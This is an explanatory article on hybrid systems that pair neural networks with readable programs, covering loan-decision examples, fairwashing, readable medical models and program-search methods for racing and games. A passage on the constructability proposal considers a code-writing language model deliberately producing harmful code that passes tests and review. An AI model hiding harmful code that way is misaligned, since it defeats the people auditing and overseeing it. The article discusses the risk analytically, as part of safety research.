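# Hybrid systems of neural learning and symbolic program search: can their decisions be read and corrected?

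## Neural networks, programs and how they are joined

A hybrid system of neural learning and symbolic program search makes decisions using both a neural network and a program. The network learns from data, and people cannot easily read what it has learned. The program is a set of rules, a formula or code that people can read and edit, and a computer usually finds it by automated search. Researchers have used such systems to play video games, drive simulated race cars and classify the behaviour of laboratory mice, and some now try similar designs on decisions about people, such as hiring or medical treatment. Much of the interest comes from the hope that, if a readable program makes the decision, people could find an unfair or mistaken reason in its text and delete it. Whether that can work depends a good deal on how the network and the program are joined, because each arrangement leaves a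 different part of the decision inside the network.

### What a neural network learns

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For a loan decision, the formula would take in facts such as the applicant's income and debts, multiply each by a weight, add up the results, apply a simple curved function to the sum, and pass the outcome to another layer that does the same. In symbols, a layer turns its input x into σ(Wx + b), where W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants and σ is the curved function. Training starts from random weights. An algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer on past cases, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

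The training procedure favours weights that jointly give good answers, without requiring any single weight to stand for anything. Even a small network with four inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 10,500 weights. If it has learned that heavy debts make a loan risky, that lesson is spread across many weights, which also contribute to other lessons. A bank could publish all 10,500 numbers and a refused applicant would still not know the reason for the refusal. In *Neurosymbolic Programming*, a survey of the field, Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues (2021) judge it nearly impossible to assign responsibility for a network's abilities even to particular layers. They define a neural component as a black-box function with no specification given in advance, whereas a symbolic component comes with readable code or at least a partial statement of what it should do.

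Researchers can still probe a network from outside. TCAV, a method the survey describes, estimates how strongly a user-defined concept influences the network's output. A concept is a named quantity between the raw input and the decision, such as "red light" or "distance to the ball". TCAV tests for traces of concepts in an already trained network, whereas many hybrid systems have concepts built in as the terms used in the program's rules.

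### Programs, languages and search

A decision program is the set of readable rules, formula or code that maps an input to a decision. An imaginary bank might use this one:

```
stability = network(applicant.statement)
if   applicant.debt > 0.4 * applicant.income:  refuse
elif applicant.missed_payments == 0:           approve
elif stability > 0.7:                          approve
else:                                          refuse
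```

The first line calls a learned neural network, which takes the applicant's written statement about their working life and returns a stability score between 0 and 1. The other four lines are plain comparisons. An applicant whose debts come to half their income can find the exact line that led to their refusal and check the arithmetic. An applicant with modest debts, one missed payment and a stability score of 0.65 can also find the line, but the result depends on the score, and nothing in the program shows why the score was not 0.75.

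The system's designers limit what such a program can contain by choosing a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose operations determine which programs the search can produce. The bank's DSL might include four quantities (income, debt, missed payments and stability), comparison, multiplication by a constant, if-then branching and two outcomes. Since it has no term for the applicant's postcode, no program written in it can refer to the postcode, but the network that produces the stability score could still use it.

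Program search automatically generates candidate programs and tests them against data, rewards or a specification. It has to find both a program's structure (which tests, in which order) and the numbers in it, here 0.4 and 0.7. The bank would give the search its records of past loans, and the search would keep the program that best predicts who repaid, often with a penalty for length. The number of possible structures grows very quickly as programs get longer, which is why so much research goes into guiding the search.

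Many of these systems make decisions in sequence. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error, a rule that chooses an action in each situation is called a policy. The 2021 survey includes a policy that a system called PROPEL found for the accelerator of a simulated race car. It uses only two of the car's 29 sensors. If the car is very nearly aligned with the track, the target engine-speed setting is 0.45, and otherwise it is 0.39. Anybody can follow that part, but both branches also contain the constants 3.54, 0.03 and 53.39, which tune a standard control formula (a PID controller) and mean little to a reader without some knowledge of engineering.

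### Ways of joining them

The loan program has a network at its input and code at its output. Chaudhuri and colleagues give the example of a program that detects a cat on a table. Networks find the cat and the table in the image, and code checks that the cat is on top of the table. The step from raw material to concept remains unreadable, whether it goes from pixels to "cat" or from a written statement to 0.65. A strict version of this design is the concept bottleneck, in which the decision may depend only on a layer of named concepts. The loan program treats the written statement this way, reducing whatever the applicant wrote to a single number. The bottleneck limits how much can pass from the network to the decision, but it does not settle whether the number measures stability. In *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming*, which covers systems that state their rules in a logic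 language, Rader and Russo (2025) call the gap between neural representations and symbols difficult to bridge.

A program can also sit above several networks and choose between them. The bank might send salaried applicants to one network and self-employed applicants to another, and let the chosen network approve or refuse. Customers could then read which network handles their application, but not why it refused them. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, NEXUS, built because rules for every joystick movement become too numerous to read. In the submarine game Seaquest, NEXUS has rules that select a skill, such as surfacing for oxygen or shooting at enemies, and a separate network for each skill picks the movements. In the fully symbolic version, the conditions of the rules never overlap, so every choice of skill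 traces back to exactly one rule. Another version lets several conditions hold at once and uses a learned estimate of the future score to choose among them. This version copes better when the submarine is both short of air and under attack, but a network again makes part of the choice.

Sometimes the program can only veto the network's choices. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition came from illegal moves. The researchers had the same model write code that checks each proposed move and sends illegal ones back with a warning. In test play on 145 text games, every move was legal. The language model still chose among the legal moves, which is most of what makes a good player. A bank could similarly override any approval by its network when an applicant's debts exceed 40% of income. A considerable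 advantage of such a rule is that an engineer can prove it holds without examining the inside of the network, as *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025) explains for robot controllers. The engineer assumes the network could output anything and checks that the whole system still respects the limit. The proof covers only the limit, so decisions within it remain as opaque as before.

The program and the network can instead run side by side, with their outputs added: h(s) = e(s) + f(s), where s is the situation, e the program and f the network. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe f as a correction to e. PROPEL uses this form during training to combine what engineers already know about control, which is written into the program, with the flexibility of the network. Suppose the bank's program gives an applicant 620 points and the cut-off is 600, but the network adds −45, so the applicant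 is refused with 575. Anyone who had read only the program would have expected an approval, because the refusal is due entirely to the network, which they cannot read. Designers can cap the correction, but a network with no cap can overturn any rule in the program. *BlendRL* (2024) describes a related design for games. A neural policy works from the pixels and a logic policy from a list of objects. Each gives a probability for every action, and a further module blends the two sets of probabilities. To explain a move, a reader would need to know how much weight the neural policy had at that moment.

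In other designs, the network helps find the program but plays no part in running it. An early system, DeepCoder, used a network to predict which components of the programming language a solution might need, so that the search could ignore programs containing any others. The bank might use a network that makes its search try comparisons of debt with income early. If the finished program calls no learned component, as with the loan program without its stability score, people can read every step of the decision. But it remains unclear why the search produced this program when others might have predicted repayment equally well.

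Distillation gives the network a larger role, as a teacher, by fitting a simpler model, here a program, to imitate the trained network. Chaudhuri and colleagues write it as e* = arg min Dist(e, f), where e* is the program in the language whose behaviour is closest to that of the network f. The method suits problems such as race driving, where a network can learn from a simulator but a direct search for a program is too hard. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies it to games and simulated robots. Each run fits ten decision trees to the recorded choices of a trained network, adding 10,000 recorded steps at every round, and a cap on the number of leaves keeps the trees small. The network itself remains unreadable, and the program only approximates it. The program's text is therefore an accurate account of the bank's decisions if the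 program makes them, but if the network makes them and the program serves only as an explanation, the text may be wrong about any case on which the two disagree.

Finally, a language model can write a program that then runs without it. A bank employee would describe the task, the model would draft the rules, and the bank's computers would then run them as ordinary code. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, had a language model write Python controllers for Atari games and revise them after each game. In Pong, an early controller moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, and the paddle kept arriving late. The model changed the target to `ball.y + ball.dy * 5`, the height the ball would reach five steps later, and halved the margin within which the paddle stood still. The score went from −8 to +18 in the next game. The finished controllers choose an action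 in about 11 microseconds, compared with 1.29 seconds when a language model chooses each action. Running without the model need not reduce performance, at least in simple settings. On 16 single-player text games, the code policies of Lou and colleagues earned an average reward of 0.870, slightly above the 0.844 of GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting. They did not try to replace the model with code in two-player games, where it is much harder to write a whole policy as code.

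We can read the line that the language model wrote for the Pong controller, even though we can't find out why the model wrote it. Controllers for simulated walking robots are harder to understand. The language model writes only a list of meaningful features, such as a joint's speed or a rhythm to pace the steps, and a numerical search fits a table of weights W that turns the features into motor commands. With six motors and twenty features, W would hold 120 fitted numbers, and a reader who understands every feature may still not be able to tell why the robot moved its leg. In the game experiments, Ahmed et al. and Emunds et al. both give their programs ready-made lists of the objects on the screen. A program that started from a camera image or an applicant's letter would need a learned component to produce such a list, and that component's workings would be as hidden as those of the bank's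 stability score.

### Ancestry

Readable decision programs are much older than the networks now used with them. Engineers built the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s without any machine learning, by interviewing specialists and typing in their knowledge as if-then rules. Like symbolic AI in general, according to Chaudhuri and colleagues, these systems handled uncertain knowledge badly and could not process images or sound. Inductive logic programming, which took shape around 1990, derives logical rules from examples and background facts. Genetic programming, from the same period, keeps a pool of candidate programs and improves it by recombining and mutating them. Researchers also began combining symbolic methods with neural networks then. In 1990 Towell and colleagues compiled hand-written rules into a network and refined it with data. Within a few years others were extracting rules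 from trained networks, but this first wave had limited practical effect. In December 2021 Chaudhuri and colleagues gave the name "neurosymbolic programming" to the work between deep learning and automated program writing. They included both programs that contain networks and pure code that a network helped to find. By 2025 Chaudhuri was also including searches led by large language models. The wider family is now usually called neurosymbolic AI. In *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026) look to its symbolic half for reasoning, explainability and interpretability, and to its neural half for flexibility and power.

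## The argument for decisions made by readable programs

Advocates of readable programs argue that people who can see the reasons for a decision can also correct them. Suppose the imaginary bank adds changes of address to its DSL, and its search finds a rule that refuses anyone who has moved twice in five years. An employee reads the rule, considers it unfair to tenants and deletes it. The bank then treats tenants the same as homeowners. That outcome depends on six premises, any of which could be false.

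1. The program makes the decision. If a network decides and the program only describes what the network does, the employee has deleted a line from a description, and the refusals continue.
2. People can read the program. In a program of several thousand rules, the address rule could go unnoticed for years.
3. The program's terms mean what their names say. If the network behind the stability score has really learned to detect fluent English, the employee will accept a rule that they would have rejected under its proper name.
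4. A factor that matters appears as a term, and people can remove it. The network might pick up an applicant's moves from the written statement, or income and missed payments might together predict who rents. In either case there is no line to delete.
5. An edit changes what the editor meant to change, and the change lasts. Applicants who no longer meet the deleted rule go on to the next one, which may refuse them as well. A new search on the same records may also bring the old rule back.
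6. The loss of performance is bearable. If the readable program makes many more bad loans than a network would, the bank will probably go back to the network.

The bank can run only the program, which ensures that the program makes the decisions. The other premises depend on the readers, the data and the task, so testing them requires experiments.

### Programs that only explain a network

A bank that distils its network into a program could publish the program and still let the network decide. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, examined how misleading the published rules could then be. They imagined a company that fears an audit of an unfair black box, meaning a model whose workings outsiders cannot see. Their algorithm, LaundryML, records the black box's decisions and searches for rule lists that imitate them. A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a computer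 tries in order until one applies. The search looks for lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × misc + β × unfairness + λK

Here misc is the share of cases on which the list and the black box disagree, and K is the number of rules. Unfairness is the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in the share of people who get a favourable decision. When β is 0, this is ordinary distillation with a penalty of λ for every rule. A higher β favours lists that look fairer than the black box. The algorithm returns many lists, and the company can show the auditor whichever suits it best.

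The researchers tried this on census records of 32,561 people and the records of 6,167 offenders in Florida. They found rule lists that closely matched an unfair black box but were considerably less unfair. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) covers decision trees and logistic regression as well as rule lists, and includes explanations 50% less unfair than the models they explained.

A program can agree with a network on most decisions and still understate the gap between the network's approval rates for men and women. Suppose the bank's network approves 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A program that refuses 50 of those men and approves 50 more women has a gap of only 10 points. It still agrees with the network on 1,900 of the 2,000 applicants, so the bank could truthfully tell an auditor that its explanation is 95% accurate.

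An explanation can also contain a factor that the real system does not use. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, anyone using ProPublica's model to correct COMPAS would look for a race term that doesn't exist. She adds that no explanation can be completely faithful, since one that was would make the black box unnecessary.

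The remedy is to let the program make the decisions. In *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis*, Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2020) gave their system 14 example commands in an invented language and had it translate ten new ones into rows of coloured circles. A network proposed sets of rules, ordinary code checked each set against the examples, and a set that passed produced the answers. The system scored 98.75% on the new commands, compared with 25% for a network that answered directly. A distilled program can also make the decisions itself if the bank switches its network off. If the program's decision then differs from the one the network would have made, the difference is no longer an error in the explanation, though the decision may be better or worse.

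### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin concludes that people should build readable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. The usual objection is that such models are less accurate. She calls this a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past offences. Her main example is a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

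```
if   age is 18 to 20 and sex is male:      predict arrest
elif age is 21 to 23 with 2 or 3 priors:   predict arrest
elif there are more than 3 priors:         predict arrest
else:                                      predict no arrest
```

"Priors" are earlier offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, the list's rates of correct and mistaken predictions are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS found the list by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. CORELS rules out large groups of lists without trying each one, and it found the best list for these data in less than a minute.

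Anyone can see from this list that being male counts against a 19-year-old defendant, and can argue about whether it should. The list doesn't include race, but age and criminal history correlate with race in all of Rudin's datasets, so its predictions could still differ a good deal between racial groups.

Short models also leave less room for data-entry errors and make omissions easier to notice. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error. Judges could hardly fail to see that a three-rule model left out the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS leaves it out, so judges must weigh it separately, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this.

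Readability may improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Reading the models revealed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data were produced, and correcting these led to significant improvements. She reports that she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a black-box model. She suggests that governments could ban black-box models wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least require companies to report how well readable models perform.

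Her argument has limits, some of which she acknowledges. Readable models take more computing and more knowledge of the subject, and many organisations have no analysts who can build them. Her strongest evidence also comes from data that somebody has already turned into meaningful features, although she believes designers can make image models partly readable without losing accuracy.

Hybrid systems are partly an attempt to go beyond such short lists. Chaudhuri accepts that readability and performance are often at odds, since linear models and shallow decision trees do poorly on complex tasks. He proposes using a richer language, in which even a short program can express a complicated computation. One such program detects when laboratory mice are sniffing each other. As Chaudhuri reads it, the program classifies two mice as sniffing if the distance between them is small, and otherwise if the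 difference between their accelerations is small. Its accuracy is 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a neural network, which is an acceptable loss for many purposes. However, the code itself consists of three formulas with nine fitted numbers, and a reader without Chaudhuri's explanation might struggle to reach the same interpretation.

Advocates also have reasons for using programs that don't depend on explaining decisions. A language that contains only sensible operations makes the search less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. The racing policies found by PROPEL, for instance, tended to cope better with changes in their surroundings than purely neural ones. Engineers can also reuse parts of programs. While solving physics problems, a system called DreamCoder built up a library of procedures, such as the dot product of two vectors, and used them in later solutions. On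 readability, Chaudhuri and colleagues claim only that such programs are commonly easier to interpret and verify than networks.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, medical researchers in the United States tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

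But a separate rule-learning system, trained on one of the project's datasets, had found that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern did exist in the records, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than other patients. If hospitals had used the rule to decide admissions, they could have sent home the kind of patients who had survived because of that care. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression.

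Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a newer kind of readable model:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a coloured map that shows the same for a pair of features. The model adds all these contributions to a baseline β₀, and a contribution of +1 multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. There are 46 features and ten pairs, so a doctor could look through all 56 terms. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 and 0.849 of two opaque methods. It was 0.014 higher than that of logistic regression, which the old networks had beaten by about 0.02.

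The asthma term again lowered the risk. A doctor can set it to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The researchers also suspected the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, because these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the science association AAAS, Caruana said the old rule-based system had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, although he believes the network had picked up both patterns. Anyone who had used those readable rules to check the network for problems in the 1990s would therefore have found the asthma problem but missed the others.

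Each of these terms is acceptable for some purposes. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the original model works well for health insurers and needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatment. The data could not have shown which use was intended, and doctors had to know how hospitals treat asthma to see what needed repair.

The case is good evidence that people can find a misleading factor in a readable model, but the model was additive rather than hybrid, with no neural network and no program found by search. Deleting a term from an additive model is also unusually simple, because the other terms stay the same. In a program with branches, deleting a line can change which tests an applicant faces. If the bank deletes the line that approves applicants with no missed payments, those applicants go on to the next test, which depends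 on the network's stability score. More decisions would then depend on a score that people can't read.

Even the additive model is not simple to correct. Deleting the asthma term leaves the chronic lung disease term, which would still lower the score of an asthmatic patient with that diagnosis. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining the model may change the remaining curves, because the features are correlated. They describe the repair but don't report how the repaired model performed. The old records would be a poor test of it, because asthmatic patients in them did die less often, so the safer model would probably look less accurate.

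### Building AI as plain code

*From Deep Learning to Constructability* (Segerie and Gédéon, 2024) proposes applying the idea to AI systems in general. Segerie and Gédéon work with CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, and describe their proposal as speculative. Language models would write an AI system as ordinary code and improve it through pull requests, which are proposed changes that other language models would review before they became part of the program. Automated tests would check each module, and the system would practise in a simulation. People would audit the finished code before release, and the system would learn nothing afterwards. A small neural network would handle any narrow task that is too hard to write as plain code, such as recognising part of an image.

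Segerie and Gédéon expect that reviewers could see what the system aims at, test its parts separately, and trace any behaviour to the change that introduced it. The language model that writes the code would be a powerful network that nobody fully understands, so Segerie and Gédéon would confine it to a laboratory and release only its audited code. The possible projects they list in CeSIA's *Constructability* range from a readable replacement for today's language models to a program that filters CVs without using protected attributes.

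The central uncertainty is whether code made of separate, understandable parts can do what large networks do. Segerie and Gédéon call this "non-connectionism scalability". They cite as favourable evidence the chess program Stockfish, whose rating rose from 2748 to 3528 between its first and tenth versions without deep learning, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. But chess has exact rules and a clear measure of success, and Stockfish's developers did adopt a neural network in 2020. Segerie and Gédéon concede that human programmers never mastered Go or everyday image recognition without deep learning. They suggest that this may be because human programmers are slow, and that language models could put in far more work. Language models have become much better at coding since 2024, but extra labour helps only if the task can be divided into parts that people understand.

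Their prototype tries this on a class of photographs, mostly of daisies. They described the flower as a head, a leaf and a stem, with the head made up of petals and a central disk. An existing tool cut the photographs into segments. They sorted these into types by hand because the language models they tried were too unreliable. They then trained a tiny network for each part and combined the results. The leaf and stem detectors were each about 90% accurate, and the flower head detector was 85% accurate. The whole system was right 76% of the time on a set in which half the images belonged to the class.

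An ordinary network with fewer than 1,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers, scored 92%. The prototype therefore made three times as many errors, although its leaf and stem detectors alone had 1,920 parameters. It did show one advantage of separate parts, because replacing the petal detector with another, trained on slightly different data, caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. But the parts were still networks, and the automatic cycle of pull requests was still a plan, so the result is little evidence of how well the full method would work.

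In the discussion of a Manifund funding request for further work, *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine-learning*, Gédéon reported that one part of the prototype had at first learned the wrong task. Even a one-layer network above it seemed able to adapt to the mistake, so the whole system's accuracy could not show whether each part detected what it was named for. She thought that combining the parts with readable code might force them to stick to their tasks, and wanted to test this. Manifund lists the request as not funded.

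Readable code can conceal faults too. A commenter on the proposal pointed to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write code that looks innocent but does something harmful. Malicious code can pass for an honest mistake, so a reviewer can rule it out completely only by ruling out all bugs. The commenter suggested strict limits on what the code may contain. Segerie and Gédéon rely on review, simulation and very thorough testing. They cite the database program SQLite, which has 590 lines of tests for every line of code, and propose training other systems to search for holes in the tests. They think the danger of deliberate deception by the model that writes the code is probably overestimated, and they adopt that as a working hypothesis. This assumption is a weak point, because tests find the faults that somebody thought to look for, and a capable model could write harmful code that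 passes them.

The code may also grow too large to audit. When Segerie and Gédéon had the language model Claude extend a description of what to look for in images, the description grew in proportion to the number of images. They think Claude could probably tidy it up at intervals, and the chess engine Stockfish gives them some hope that a system can improve without getting longer. For a very capable system, however, they roughly estimate 10 million concepts at ten lines each, or 100 million lines. A person who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need about nine and a half years to read it all. Segerie and Gédéon accept that the code might be huge and would have AI systems help with the audit, but people would then depend on networks they cannot read to understand what the program does.

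## Searching for a program with a trained network as guide

Even a program short enough to read can be very hard to find. Suppose the bank's DSL allows 20 tests, such as whether debts exceed 40% of income, and each test can lead to approval or refusal, which makes 40 possible rules. There are then 3,200 possible lists of two rules and a default outcome, about 205 million with five rules, and about 21 quadrillion with ten. A computer that tried a million lists per second would need more than 600 years to try every list of ten rules.

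A network has even more possible settings, but training can follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights reduce the error. Programs rarely have a gradient to follow. There is nothing halfway between "debt" and "income", and replacing ">" with "<" reverses a rule. A number such as the debt limit can be changed gradually, but raising it from 0.40 to 0.41 has no effect unless some past applicant's debts lie between the two, in which case it reverses a decision. The error stays flat and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

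Some researchers get around this by giving logical rules weights that gradient descent can train, and others ask a language model to propose the code. Four systems published between 2018 and 2020 instead guided the search with a network trained on the task itself.

### Copying a network that can already drive

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a readable program that could drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. They sought e* = arg max R(e), the program with the highest expected total reward R(e) for driving fast and close to the middle of the track. On the easier of two tracks, the best program found by direct search took 2 minutes 7 seconds per lap, more than twice as long as a network. On the harder track, Aalborg, twelve hours of direct search produced no program that could finish the race.

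Their method, neurally directed program search (NDPS), replaces the reward with a simpler target. They first train a network by reinforcement learning and then look for the program with the smallest distance from it:

d(e) = Σ ‖e(h) − n(h)‖, summed over all h in H

Here n is the network, h is a record of recent sensor readings, and H is a collection of such records. Checking whether a program turns the wheel as far as the network does at one moment is much easier than working out how that turn will affect the whole lap.

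The researchers also supply a sketch, a template that every program must fit. Each program is either a PID controller or a set of if-then tests that choose between several. A PID controller computes c₁P + c₂I + c₃D, where P is the gap between a sensor reading and its target, I is the sum of recent gaps, and D is the latest change in the reading. The search works as follows:

1. The network drives a lap, and the computer records the sensor readings and the network's actions.
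2. The search generates a pool of programs that imitate these actions, lets each one drive, and keeps the one with the highest reward.
3. That program drives a lap. For every reading on the way, the computer looks up what the network would have done and adds the answer to H.
4. The search generates programs with a similar structure, starting with the shortest. It fits their constants by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next numbers to try, and keeps the program closest to the network.
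5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the reward stops rising.

Step 3 is included because an imperfect program gets into situations that a good driver never meets. If the program steers towards a wall, the network's laps contain no example of how to recover. When the researchers left this step out, the search ran for twelve hours without finding a program that could finish either track. The search also failed on both tracks without the sketch.

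The finished programs were slower than the networks. A lap of the easier track took the program 61.6 seconds, 13% longer than the network's 54.3, and a lap of Aalborg took it 45% longer. But the programs steered far more smoothly. The standard deviation of the steering commands was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network on the easier track, and 0.25 and 0.90 on Aalborg. The programs also drove better with faulty sensors. When the two sensors that the program depends on had a 50% chance of being blocked, the program drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, and the network drove 21. The researchers also tried each driver on two tracks it had not trained on. The programs finished all four races, and the networks crashed in all four.

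The if-then tests contributed little. A program without any was only 0.04 seconds slower per lap on the easier track and about six seconds slower on Aalborg. Much of the programs' ability must therefore have come from the PID formula, which engineers had known for decades and the researchers had written into the sketch.

### Were the programs better, or only slower?

The results on unfamiliar tracks became a standard argument for programs. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected a simpler explanation, that slow cars have less trouble with unfamiliar bends. They trained new networks with the reward

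βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track, and d its distance from the middle. The original experiments had used β = 1. Halving β made speed less valuable, so the networks drove more cautiously.

The cautious networks were unreliable to train. Only 13 of 30 learned to finish the easier track, and only four of 15 learned to finish Aalborg. Among the 13, 76% also finished one unfamiliar track and 69% the other. All four that learned Aalborg finished both of the unfamiliar tracks paired with it. The cautious networks averaged 77 seconds a lap on the easier track, slower than the NDPS program, but on Aalborg they were 14 seconds faster than the program. The earlier networks seem to have crashed mainly because their reward had taught them to drive too fast.

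How well a policy generalizes also depends on its inputs. In Karel, a simulated robot moves around a grid, and researchers test whether a policy learned on a small grid works on one of 100 × 100 squares. A network that received the entire grid as input scored close to zero on the large one. A simpler network that received only the limited observations available to the programs and its own previous action got a perfect score on four of the five tasks. Programs found by a system called LEAPS got a perfect score on two.

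Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have an advantage, but on different problems. They recommend tests that require a data structure such as a stack, which is hard for networks to learn. If the bank's program does well with new kinds of applicants, the reason might be a cautious lending target or a short list of inputs, and the bank could give a network both.

### Weighting the mistakes that matter

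NDPS measures how far the program's actions differ from the network's, but not how much harm the difference does. A small steering error on a straight counts as much as the same error before a sharp bend. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) dealt with this in VIPER, which distils a network into a decision tree.

VIPER uses the network's estimates of future reward. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and then following the network, and V(s) is the total if the network also chooses the first action. A tree π that picks another action loses V(s) − Q(s, π(s)). Added up over the situations the tree meets in a game, these losses equal, on average, the reward it gives up compared with the network. This is therefore the right quantity to minimise, but ordinary tree-fitting algorithms cannot minimise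 it directly. VIPER instead gives each situation a weight equal to the cost of the worst possible mistake:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), taking the minimum over all actions a

Suppose that in Pong the ball is far away, and moving up, moving down and staying still are worth 10, 9.9 and 9.9 points. The weight is the difference between the best and worst values, here 0.1. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the same moves might be worth 10, 2 and 6, which gives a weight of 8. VIPER fits the tree to a random sample of recorded situations, and it is 80 times as likely to pick the second situation as the first. Each new tree then plays some games, the network provides the correct action for every situation that came up, and VIPER adds these examples to the data for the next tree. VIPER finally keeps the best tree.

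In Atari Pong, with the positions of the ball and paddle supplied as numbers, a tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score of 21. Without the weights, a perfect score took 7,967 nodes. A tree with three nodes balanced a pole on a moving cart for the full test. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree earned a reward of 4,014, only 4% less than the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes. In that case, premise 6 holds easily but premise 2 almost certainly fails. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees are not the best available compromise between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the distilled tree will also perform poorly if no tree can approximate the network well.

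Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can verify them. They tested this on a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. A tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in trials, but a verification tool that checks every permitted starting position found a failure. From one position near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and missed the ball. The original network did not make that mistake, so distillation had introduced it. The researchers located the faulty region and added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer move there. The tool then proved, in under five seconds, that the corrected tree never loses.

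This is close to what advocates of readable programs hope for, but the tool could search for faults only because the rules of Pong define exactly what counts as losing. To use such a tool, a bank would first have to define an unfair refusal just as precisely.

### Improving the program and the network in turn

A network that trains without regard to the DSL may end up driving in a way that no short program can copy. PROPEL, which found the accelerator policy with two engine-speed settings, keeps the network close to the program throughout. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, describe its goal as finding the program π in the language with the lowest expected total cost J(π), where driving slowly or off-centre is costly. Each round has two steps:

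- **Update.** PROPEL holds the program fixed, adds a network f to it, and trains f by gradient to minimise J(π + λf). The small number λ limits the network's influence.
- **Project.** It then searches for the program π′ closest to this mixture, the one that minimises ‖π′ − (π + λf)‖². As in NDPS, the search imitates recorded actions and collects new examples by letting each candidate drive.

Suppose the first program uses an engine-speed setting of 0.39 everywhere, and the network learns to add 0.06 whenever the car is aligned with the track. The projection can turn this into an if-then rule that uses 0.45 when the car is aligned and 0.39 otherwise. PROPEL then trains the next network to improve on this new program. It discards the last network, so the final policy is pure code. The search in the second step is never exact, but the researchers prove, under simplifying assumptions, that its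 errors do not build up from round to round.

They trained every system 25 times on each of five tracks. The table gives the median lap time in seconds and, in brackets, the share of runs that ended in a crash. "Crash" in place of a time means more than half the runs crashed.

| Track | Network | NDPS | VIPER | PROPEL with PID programs | PROPEL with trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 79 (24%) | 108 (24%) | 84 (24%) | 94 (4%) | 78 (4%) |
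| E-Road | 90 (28%) | 127 (28%) | 88 (28%) | 119 (4%) | 79 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 101 (40%) | 163 (40%) | 111 (40%) | 147 (12%) | 110 (16%) |
| Ruudskogen | crash (68%) | crash (68%) | crash (68%) | 125 (16%) | 119 (24%) |
| Alpine-2 | crash (92%) | crash (92%) | crash (92%) | 257 (16%) | 236 (36%) |

NDPS and VIPER crashed exactly as often as the networks they copied. PROPEL's PID programs were 19% to 46% slower than the network on the three tracks that the network could usually finish, but they crashed much less. PROPEL's trees were about as fast as the network on G-Track, faster on E-Road and 9% slower on Aalborg.

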